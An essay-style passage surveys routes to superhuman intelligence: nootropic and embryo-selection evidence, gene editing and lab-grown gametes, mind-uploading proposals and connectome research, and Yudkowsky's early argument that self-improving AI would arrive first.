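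Yudkowsky (1996) argues in *Algernon's Law* that any simple change that makes people much more intelligent must have side effects that outweighed its benefits to our ancestors. Mutations constantly produce small changes to the brain. If one simple change greatly raised intelligence without such side effects, it would have appeared long ago and its carriers would have had more children, so everyone would have it by now. For example, suppose a drug improves memory by making a single receptor more active. A mutation could do the same, so a cautious buyer would ask why people are not born with the more active receptor.

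By 1999 he had added the word "major", so that the law covered only simple changes with large effects. He compared it to Murphy's Law, which engineers respect although it is not a law of physics, and said it "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident." He suggested several ways to do this. A change that was a disadvantage to our ancestors might be tolerable today. Engineers could also combine changes that would each be harmful alone, whereas evolution would need eons to assemble such a combination. Finally, evolution favors what spreads a person's genes, which may not be what is good for the person.

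Yudkowsky's own plan accepted that strengthening some abilities would weaken others. He guessed that each emotion triggers a particular mental skill, so that despair, for instance, makes people search for the causes of a failure. Surgeons would implant a device that kept one emotional center active throughout childhood. The brain would then devote more neurons to the matching skill and fewer to others, producing what he called a Specialist. He admitted that there was basically no way to predict which abilities would suffer, and wanted tests on chimpanzees before children. He offered no experiment that confirmed the link between emotions and skills, and children could hardly give meaningful consent to losing abilities nobody could name in advance.

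Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turn the same worry into a more useful test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why we have not already evolved to have it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Evolution fitted people to a life of hunting and gathering, and the tradeoffs have since changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that used more energy could have killed them, but people with plenty of food could sustain one. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, but surgeons can now deliver a large-headed baby by caesarean section.

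Evolution favors whatever spreads genes, but people want other things, a mismatch called value discordance. Contraception works against the spread of genes, yet most people who use it consider it an improvement. Someone might likewise want more mathematical ability than would have helped an ancestor raise children.

*Evolutionary restrictions.* People have tools and materials that evolution lacked, so they can sometimes make improvements that evolution could not, even if their engineering skill is mediocre.

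This is only partly a reply to Yudkowsky, because he had already listed similar exceptions. The newer version has the advantage of sorting proposals. A hypothetical drug that gave people more mental energy in return for more calories would pass easily. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about modafinil, which keeps people awake, because sleep probably does more than save energy, and a person who sleeps less may lose something that extra food cannot replace. But passing the test only removes one reason to expect failure, and someone still has to find an enhancement that works.

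### What stimulants do for healthy people

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of 47 studies of modafinil and two stimulants used for attention disorders, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine. The studies compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) and methylphenidate by 0.21. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would equal about two and three points. That conversion is generous, because the tests mostly measured attention and memory. The gains also wear off with the drug.

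Smart drugs look less useful on harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 healthy adults to solve versions of the knapsack problem, in which one must pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. On different days each person took modafinil, methylphenidate, amphetamine or a placebo. The drugs made people work longer and try more combinations, but the combinations were more random and people were no more likely to find the best answer. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

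Andreas Franke and colleagues tested 39 chess players on modafinil, methylphenidate and caffeine in 2017 and found a similar pattern. The players thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time, so their overall results did not clearly improve. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, the players did somewhat better on modafinil and methylphenidate. These drugs may therefore help someone who has unlimited time and needs to keep going.

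These results fit the evolutionary argument fairly well. Bostrom and Sandberg suggested that concentration drugs might work because our ancestors needed to notice predators, while modern work rewards people for ignoring distractions. That would explain a modest gain in attention without a gain in reasoning. No drug tested so far has come close to lifting a healthy adult above the human range.

### The search for genes for intelligence

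Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for roughly half of the variation in adult IQ in wealthy countries. In the 1990s researchers hoped that a few genes would explain much of it, and compared small groups of people to find them. In 1998 Michael Chorney, Robert Plomin and colleagues reported that one version of the gene IGF2R was about twice as common among very intelligent children as among others. Four years later Plomin and other colleagues tested a larger sample and found no difference.

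Most of the other candidates failed too. In 2012 Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested twelve variants that earlier studies had linked to intelligence, using three samples totaling nearly 10,000 people. If the earlier findings had been right, 10 to 15 of the 32 tests should have found a link. Only one did, which is about what chance would produce.

The early studies failed because they looked for large effects, and common variants have tiny ones. In 2013, Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues studied the education of about 126,000 people, and each of the strongest variants they found explained about 0.02 percent of the differences in schooling. If half of all copies of a gene carry a variant that explains 0.02 percent of the variation in IQ, each copy of the variant adds about 0.3 points. Researchers who test a million variants must set a very strict standard to avoid false alarms. They would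 need roughly 150,000 people for an even chance of detecting this variant, so a study of a hundred children had almost no chance of finding it.

The small effects also weaken Algernon's Law. Natural selection acts very weakly on a variant worth a third of a point, so both versions can survive in the population for a long time without either having a serious hidden drawback. Variants associated with higher intelligence also carry a slightly higher risk of autism, but they tend to carry a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and attention disorders, so genes for intelligence are not bad for health as a rule. Inheriting many favorable variants at once would be lucky but natural, and it probably happened to most of the very intelligent people alive today.

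A polygenic score adds up thousands of these small effects to predict a trait. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied the education of 1.1 million people and built a score that explained 11 to 13 percent of the differences in schooling and 7 to 10 percent of the differences in performance on cognitive tests. Those figures come from people of European descent. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, a score predicts best in people who resemble those in the original study, and it is more useful for describing populations than for predicting one person's outcome.

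Such scores also predict differences between strangers better than between siblings. Parents with high-scoring genes pass many of them on, but they also tend to have more education and money, which affects how their children grow up, so the score's predictions reflect both influences. Siblings share a home, so a difference between their scores cannot reflect a difference between their parents. In 2019 Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in British twins that predictions of intelligence and school results were about 60 percent stronger between families than within them. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues, using data on three million people, found that only about half of their education score's effect remained after they accounted for the parents' own scores. Embryos from one couple are siblings, so the weaker prediction applies when choosing among them.

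### What choosing among ten embryos would gain

In vitro fertilization (IVF) already produces several embryos, of which a clinic usually transfers one at a time. A clinic could remove a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA, calculate its score and transfer the embryo with the highest. The average gain in IQ over choosing at random is about:

gain = E(max of n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by two because the variance of scores among siblings is about half that among unrelated people. E(max of n) is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and only 2.51 for a hundred, because each additional embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

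With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5.2 IQ points, if the score works as well among siblings as among strangers. If the score keeps half of its effect within families, the gain falls to 2.6 points, and if it keeps two-thirds, to 3.4, so a fair estimate is about three points.

The answer depends mainly on how good the score is. These gains do not include the correction for families:

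| Share of IQ variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10 percent | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 33 percent | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50 percent | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The table shows why published estimates differ so much. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. They assumed that, with future science, predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gave an upper limit of 9 points for ten embryos, because the common variants that researchers measured seemed to explain at least 33 percent of the variation, and a score based on those variants cannot explain more than they do.

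In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues used the scores that existed at the time. They expected a gain of about 2.5 points, close to the table's figure for five embryos and a 5 percent score. They used the same statistics as Shulman and Bostrom and disagreed mainly about which score to use. Their paper is the better guide to what a couple could buy now, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a reasonable guide to the most that better scores might achieve. Even Shulman and Bostrom predicted "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years from selection alone.

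An average gain of three points would be hard to see in any one family. Siblings' IQs typically differ by much more than that for reasons the score does not capture, so the chosen child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Karavani and colleagues also studied large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest, although scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence.

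In practice the gain would usually be smaller still. Many couples do not have ten healthy embryos to choose from, especially if the woman is older. If the best embryo does not lead to a birth, the clinic has to use the next best.

Small gains could still matter if everyone had them. If a whole generation gained three points, the share of people above 145 would nearly double, from about 1.3 in a thousand to 2.6. But only about one American baby in forty is conceived through IVF, and most of their parents have no other reason to pay for this kind of test. The additional people above 145 would be useful to science, but they would be only as intelligent as some people already are, so they would not be superhuman in Vinge's sense. They would also take about twenty years to grow up.

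### What clinics offer and what regulators allow

Companies began selling embryo selection for intelligence well before doctors' organizations approved of it. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics had offered couples a gain of more than six IQ points and charged up to $50,000 to assess 100 embryos. To gain six points by choosing among ten embryos, couples would need a genetic score that explains about 13 or 14 percent of the variation in IQ and predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between unrelated people. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 service that let parents compare embryos on many traits, including predicted IQ. Nobody can yet compare these promises with results, because the children are too young and no trial has assigned couples to selection at random.

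The medical literature is much less enthusiastic. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against using polygenic scores to select embryos in clinical care. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the practice as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not patients. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined scores for breast cancer in families and embryos. Choosing by score instead of by the embryo's appearance typically changed the chosen embryo's rank by only 10 to 12 points, and the study does not support using such scores on their own. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021) similarly expects few benefits from selecting against disease.

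These sources are mostly about disease, but the weaknesses they describe apply equally to intelligence. Laws differ more between countries than medical opinion does. British clinics may test embryos only for serious inherited conditions, so they cannot legally select embryos for predicted IQ. The United States has no federal law against doing so.

### Editing embryos and growing eggs

Gene editing could in principle give an embryo variants that neither parent has, while selection can only choose among the embryos the parents produce. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was imitating. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

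Editing for intelligence would be far harder, because there is no single gene to change. At 0.3 points for each copy, an embryo would need fifty correct edits to gain 15 points, assuming the effects add up. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A score can use a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does, and editing the first would achieve nothing. Even one edit is risky at present. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues found that human embryos often lost part or all of a chromosome after the editing tool cut it.

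Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three organizations of gene and cell therapy specialists called for a ten-year international moratorium on such pregnancies. Some investors expect the rules to change. Later in 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, which it said was meant to prevent disease.

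Eggs grown from other cells would matter more for intelligence because they would remove the limit on how many embryos a couple can have, but the table shows that going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 60 percent to the gain. Carl Shulman described a method in 2009 that could produce a larger gain. *Iterated embryo selection* explains that a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Several generations could pass before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as many as 65 points, and ten rounds as many as 130.

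Those are the only figures in this area that imply someone beyond the human range, and they are also the least certain. Researchers can check a score only on people who exist. Nobody knows whether effects that are additive between IQs of 85 and 130 would remain additive up to 200, or what else would change in a brain with thousands of variants all selected in one direction. Algernon's Law is a better objection here than to a single round of selection, because natural selection has never acted on such a combination.

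The method also needs human eggs and sperm that laboratories cannot yet make. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016 and got healthy pups from them, but nobody has reported a human birth from such an egg. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei it had removed. It fertilized the 82 resulting eggs. About 9 percent developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes, and the researchers expected it would take at least another decade before they could try the method in patients. Because each of these eggs starts as a donated one, the technique would not provide the unlimited supply that repeated selection requires.

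## Mind uploading

Drugs and genetic changes leave the mind in the brain, which is hard to alter and slow to grow. Uploading would move it to a computer, where engineers could speed it up, save it and copy it. People have proposed two main ways to do this, one for a living patient and one for a dead brain.

### Two procedures

Moravec described the operation on a living patient in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and replaces the brain one thin layer at a time:

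1. The surgeon places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. As *Pattern Identity* recounts, the instruments scan the first few millimeters and build a three-dimensional chemical map. They also pick up the signals that pass between neurons.
2. A computer writes a program that imitates the top layer of tissue. It gives the program the same incoming signals as the tissue and adjusts it until the outgoing signals match.
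3. The patient presses a button that lets the program take over from the tissue for a moment. If anything feels different, the surgeon adjusts the program again.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects the rest of the brain.
5. The hand moves slightly deeper and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The body dies, and the patient carries on in the computer, which can control a new body.

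The other procedure, destructive scanning, starts after death. Technicians soak the brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces the connections between neurons. Researchers must then work out how every cell and connection behaved in life, and write a program that behaves the same way.

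Moravec's operation requires the surgeon to measure every neuron while it is working, which is still far beyond anyone's ability. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. They expect physical limits to make this extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can take as long as they need, so scanning is the more practical method, though many people would refuse it.

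### Whether a scanned copy is the same person

Moravec believed that a person is a pattern, the process going on in the head and body, and that anything that preserves the process preserves the person. His opponents thought a person could not survive without the original brain, or at least without an unbroken connection to it.

Opponents of the view that you would survive as your upload can point to a scan that does no harm. Suppose a machine records your brain while you lie on a table, and an upload with all your memories starts up across the room. You are still on the table, and you would not agree to die just because the upload exists. The upload seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying your brain during the scan would make the upload you.

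Moravec's operation is a good reply, because the patient never notices a moment of death. Chalmers later developed this argument by imagining a machine that replaces one percent of a brain each month. If the person survives each step, they survive the whole process. The machine could instead finish in a day or a second, and it is difficult to name a speed at which the person would no longer survive. Chalmers still thought that gradual uploading, with the patient conscious throughout, was the safest kind. No experiment could settle whether the person survives, since an upload made quickly or gradually would remember being the original and insist that it was.

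The question mattered in practice to den Otter, a member of the Extropians list who hoped to be among the first people to upload. In July 1999 he called scanning "utterly useless from the individual's point of view" and said he would not waste time on it. He wanted to replace the brain gradually, using interfaces and other enhancements. Yudkowsky answered that a rough, destructive scan would probably be possible before a perfect, harmless one, and pointed out that den Otter was also giving up any chance of a backup. Den Otter's view of identity therefore committed him to working on living brains, where the technical problems are much harder, while someone who agreed with Moravec could arrange to have their brain preserved and wait.

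### Merkle's estimate for a whole brain

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, argued that mapping a human brain would cost less than $1 billion and would become feasible between 1999 and 2009. He thought that studying natural brains might be a faster way to build AI than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch.

Merkle began with the finest nerve fibers, which he took to be 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) wide. In a cross-section, such a fiber looks like a small circle, and he reasoned that a microscope could show it reliably if it could resolve a line one-tenth as wide as the circle. He therefore divided the brain into cubes 10 nanometers on a side, called voxels:

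1,350 cubic centimeters × 10¹² cubic microns per cubic centimeter × 10⁶ voxels per cubic micron = about 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels.

Merkle proposed cutting the brain into about 70,000 slices, each one micron thick and spanning the whole width of the brain, because slices only 10 nanometers thick would be too numerous and too fragile to handle. An electron microscope would view each slice from about 300 angles, and a computer would combine the views to reconstruct 100 layers inside it, much as a CAT scanner does with X-rays. Scanning the whole brain would take a thousand microscopes three years. Each microscope would have 2.4 milliseconds to photograph a square 100 microns wide, which is too little time to stop and start between pictures, so he suggested mounting the slices on a spinning disk and reading them like a phonograph record.

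The microscopes would cost $500 million, half the budget. Computing would cost $340 billion at the prices of the time, but Merkle expected prices to fall by a factor of 100 every decade. That would reduce the computing cost to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. By his figures, the project's total cost would not fall close to its budget until about 2004.

The raw images would take up about 10²² bits, more than he thought anyone could store by then. He proposed to analyze them as they arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its branches, type and connections. At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, this would take 10¹⁷ bits, which would already fit on optical tape costing less than $100 million.

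This plan required software that could trace neurons without human help, and nobody had written it. Merkle argued that computers would eventually learn to do it because people already could. He admitted that he could not tell from this argument whether it would take a few years or a few centuries, but he thought research at the time gave good grounds for optimism. He said little about how to infer a brain's activity from its structure, beyond suggesting that chemical stains could reveal what different parts of a neuron do.

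### Hanson's economics of uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if people could upload minds before they could design an AI. He compared uploading to moving software from one kind of computer to another. A programmer can move an old payroll program to a new machine without knowing how it calculates tax, as long as she knows what each instruction does. In a brain, the instructions would be small parts such as synapses or cells. If researchers knew how each part responds to its neighbors, and copied all the parts and connections from a real brain, the copy should behave like the original, even without a theory of intelligence.

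Hanson expected a good enough model of the brain's parts to exist, because each part interacts mainly with its neighbors and a brain keeps working after small disturbances. He conceded that the model might be hard to find. A serious mistake in it, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, would probably drive the simulated mind mad.

Once the first upload worked, it would be easy to make more, because uploads are digital and can be copied. Hanson made this point in reply to Dan Clemmensen, who said in 1996 that he did not see how uploads could multiply any faster than people made of flesh. A copy of a skilled upload could start work immediately, without the roughly twenty years of care and schooling that a new human worker needs.

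Hanson used contract lawyers as an example. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy needs $10,000 a year to run its computer and repay the loan for it. An uploaded lawyer who thinks such a life is worth living will agree to make a copy, and the copy may do the same. The copies compete for the same work, so wages fall toward $10,000. Even if nearly all uploads refuse, a single willing lawyer can fill the profession with copies of herself. Human lawyers who need more than $10,000 a year for food and rent have to find other work, until uploads learn those jobs too.

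The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, and much faster than total wealth. Uploads who wanted many copies of themselves would soon outnumber the rest, so Hanson expected evolution to favor minds that valued life even when it was hard or short. He calculated that if engineers could build computers atom by atom, an upload could live in a body 7 millimeters tall that moved about 260 times faster than a human one and used 16 watts, and that billions of these uploads could share a single high-rise building.

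Hanson thought the change would be slower at first because early uploads would have clumsy bodies, or none, and thousands of copies of one person would have few new ideas between them. The argument does not depend on whether an upload is the same person as the original, because a copy who was legally and philosophically a different person would lower wages just as much.

Hanson wrote that because total wealth would rise, everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them. This is true only if the gains reach people who have nothing to sell but their work. A retired lawyer who owned shares in a computer factory would become rich, but a young lawyer with student debts would depend on the tax. Whether uploads would keep human sympathies under such competition is a separate question.

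### Doubts in the 1990s

Den Otter accepted Billy Brown's warning that uploading would be difficult, and assumed that it was harder than building a conscious AI. He concluded that people should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage AI.

In January 1999, during a discussion of paths to uploading, Anders Sandberg disputed Yudkowsky's argument that people would become smarter if someone could add neurons to the brain and integrate them. Sandberg laughed at this "as a neuroscientist". The number of neurons limits how much information a brain can hold, he wrote, but "it is the connection structure that makes us smart", and nobody knew how to connect new neurons in the right way. If he was right, a scan would have to recover the connections very accurately, and a bigger computer might make an upload think faster but would not by itself make it more intelligent.

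Yudkowsky told den Otter that high-fidelity uploading "simply isn't possible without a transhuman observer to help", and that anyone who tried it before one existed would be a suicide volunteer. He admitted that he might be wrong and did not explain which step was beyond human ability. Researchers have since come to rely on AI to trace neurons, which gives his claim some support, but they use specialized programs that ordinary scientists run and correct. Nobody has attempted an upload good enough to test his claim.

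### The difference between a map and a working brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the first detailed technical study of the whole uploading process. They distinguished simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs down to a chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A connectome, which is a map of the brain's connections, does nothing until researchers add rules for how the neurons behave, so it is neither a simulation nor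 an emulation.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how difficult it is to add those rules. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its roughly 300 neurons and 5,000 chemical synapses, after 15 years of work in which they traced the cells by hand. Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe could not use feedback from its body to guide its movements. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, includes that feedback and moves toward food in a realistic zigzag. But it has only 136 neurons, and because the map did not include the strengths of the synapses, its creators adjusted them until the model's neural activity resembled recordings from real worms.

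The map also leaves out some of the worm's signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections may also vary between worms of the same age, so a map assembled from several animals, as White's was, does not describe any one of them.

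Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model with simple rules. Each neuron adds up the pulses it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from its likely chemical messenger. They fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they used for every synapse and chose so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors strongly activated a neuron that extends its mouthparts.

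The team then tested the model on feeding and grooming, for example by switching off a simulated neuron and the matching neuron in living flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. This is good evidence that a map can reveal much about how a brain works, at least for simple reflexes that researchers already understood well. But the simulated neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas real ones are active all the time. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections, most of the chemistry that changes a fly's state, and all learning, so it cannot form memories.

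In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the control of Shiu's model. The engineers had linked a small number of the model's output neurons to existing programs for moving the body, so the video is weak evidence that the brain's wiring produced the movements. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues had already produced convincing walking and flight in a virtual fly using an ordinary artificial neural network and no brain map. To show that they had uploaded a particular fly, researchers would need to train it, scan it and find that the emulation remembered the training. None of these models has passed such a test.

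In mammals, mapping a brain and simulating one are still separate efforts. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before cutting the tissue, the researchers recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the data are unusually useful for studying how structure relates to activity. But the cube is only about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. They had no complete map, so they generated most of the connections from statistics. The simulation may therefore behave like a mouse cortex in general, but it cannot be an upload of a particular mouse.

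### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the size of each brain and the images it would produce, and the usual estimate of 86 billion human neurons. The last two rows estimate the cost of reconstructing each brain and the time people would spend correcting the map. The cost is the number of neurons multiplied by $100, the approximate cost per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. The time is the number of neurons multiplied by the time people spent per neuron correcting the fly map.

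| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 440 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Images at 10 nanometers | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Human correction at the fly's rate | 33 person-years | 16,500 person-years | 20 million person-years |

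The cost estimates for the mouse and human may be too low for current methods, since mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. But costs could fall quickly. The newest AI tracing programs make about a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues think these programs have already made it affordable to map a cubic millimeter of mammalian brain completely.

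Merkle's estimate of 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels would fill about 2.6 billion terabytes at two bytes each, which is within the range of modern estimates. He may have been too optimistic about resolution, because Hayworth (2012) reports that the finest fibers can be only 40 nanometers wide and that slices 50 nanometers thick are too coarse to trace them reliably. The method Hayworth favored removes tissue with a beam of ions and reaches a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 10 nanometers, which would produce four times as many voxels as Merkle estimated.

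Merkle greatly underestimated the cost and the time needed. A billion dollars for 86 billion neurons is about one cent each, or three cents in today's money, while the recent cost of reconstructing a neuron is $100. That cost has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm, a factor of 165 in about forty years. At that rate, reaching Merkle's price would take another sixty years or so. By the end of the twenty years he predicted, nobody had mapped even a fly's brain, and the largest detailed map of human brain tissue still covers only about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Researchers had identified some 16,000 neurons in it and fully checked 104.

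Merkle correctly identified automatic tracing as the hardest part of the job, but underestimated how long it would take. The delay makes storage more expensive, because researchers can't discard the images while people still need them to check and correct the tracing. The images of that cubic millimeter of human tissue take up 1.4 petabytes, according to Andrii Rusanov of the technology site ITC, who puts the cost of storing a whole brain at the same scale at $50 billion. At that price per terabyte, Merkle's stick figures would cost less than $400,000 to store. Better compression could help, since recent methods have made such images up to 128 times smaller.

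Computing power is a smaller obstacle to running an upload, at least if simple models of neurons are good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second with simple spiking neurons and 10²² with detailed electrical models. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the mouse imply between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ for a human brain with simple neurons, if each human neuron takes no more computing than a mouse neuron. The largest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸, though they might move signals between processors too slowly to run the brain at normal speed.

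Nobody knows whether simplified models of neurons are good enough for an upload, or which of the brain's chemical details it would need. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to answer these questions first in worms, young zebrafish and flies, by recording an animal's brain activity, disturbing individual neurons and then mapping the same brain. If researchers can learn rules that predict what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, they could apply them to a dead human brain whose activity nobody recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

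## The case that standalone AI would come first

Drugs, implants, edited genes and uploads all start from a brain that nobody designed and nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky argued that this would make them slower routes to the singularity than a machine built from scratch. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message dated January 1, announced *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed building such a machine by 2010. Most of the Plan is about how to do it. The section on "IA and AI" takes up 4 of the document's 403 kilobytes, according to the message's table of contents, so readers have to piece together much of the case from the rest of the Plan and his earlier writing.

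### Why a program could improve faster than a brain

One argument that standalone AI would come first is that programs are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher with an idea for making a program reason better can edit the code, run it that afternoon and restore the old version if the idea fails. To improve a person's reasoning, she needs surgery or a drug trial, and she may not be able to undo the change. If the change has to begin in infancy, testing it takes about twenty years.

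An AI could eventually do the editing itself. In the Plan, Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who fills in a picture pixel by pixel, because people have a part of the brain for vision but none for code. He wanted to give an AI a "codic cortex" to perceive a program's structure as directly as people perceive shapes. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) used chess to illustrate another possible advantage. A combination of Kasparov and Deep Blue could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, "blink out for a fraction of a second" while it checked a million moves, then go on thinking. He therefore expected an AI with every human ability to be well beyond human already.

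The essay describes the feedback loop in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's code gets out of it. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent again, even on the same hardware. As in Yudkowsky's later debate with Hanson, the process takes off only if each gain leads to another at least as large. He guessed that a seed AI would stall while it could only tune its existing parts, and would break through once it understood its own architecture well enough to design new ones.

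Yudkowsky was answering the philosopher Max More, a co-founder of *Extropy*, who was sure that people would build a human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky found a good argument for More's view. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps any mind tends to get stuck there. His own Algernon's Law, which holds that simple improvements to the brain have hidden drawbacks, seemed to support this. He replied that human brains do not redesign themselves. Genes determine how a child's neurons connect, and the child's intelligence plays no part in the design. The human level might therefore be a limit for evolution but not for a mind that can rewrite its own architecture. He still conceded that More could be right and thought an AI might stay at the human level for as long as ten years.

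This is a good reason to doubt that AI would have to stop at the human level, but a weaker reason to expect AI before enhanced people. In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that human intelligence "isn't all that hard to enhance", since giving more neurons to one mental skill would improve it, though he admitted this would be difficult to prove without further experiments. He was unsure whether an enhanced person could keep improving. He noted that neurons run at only about 200 cycles a second, and he did not know whether he could make himself superhuman even if he could reprogram his own. He thought he would probably cripple himself first.

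### Where extra money would help

Yudkowsky also thought AI was the easiest route to speed up. Programmers anywhere could work on it over the internet, as they did on the free operating system Linux. Companies would pay for early versions that found bugs and made software cheaper to write, and would then have a reason to fund better ones. The computer industry would take an interest for commercial reasons and build most of what a seed AI needed. He estimated about $100,000 would get the project started, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years.

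He saw no such advantage in enhancement. He thought the most powerful methods would attach microscopic devices to individual neurons, which would require nanotechnology that could operate safely inside a living person. Nanotechnology weapons would only have to work in the open air, so he expected them to come first. This argument applies to the most ambitious kind of enhancement, but not to drugs or to a headband that reads signals through the skull.

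His claim that money would speed up AI also conflicts with his account of how hard the work is. He called the creation of a mind "the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence" and wrote that a superhuman AI would require more genius than any single breakthrough in history. A rich industry can hire a thousand programmers to improve a debugging tool, but he had no way to ensure that any of them would have the necessary ideas. He relied mostly on his own ideas and hoped they would be enough.

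### The CRNS dates

Yudkowsky compared the routes by their CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") dates, which are when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first. The date for uploading, for example, assumes that nobody has nanotechnology by then.

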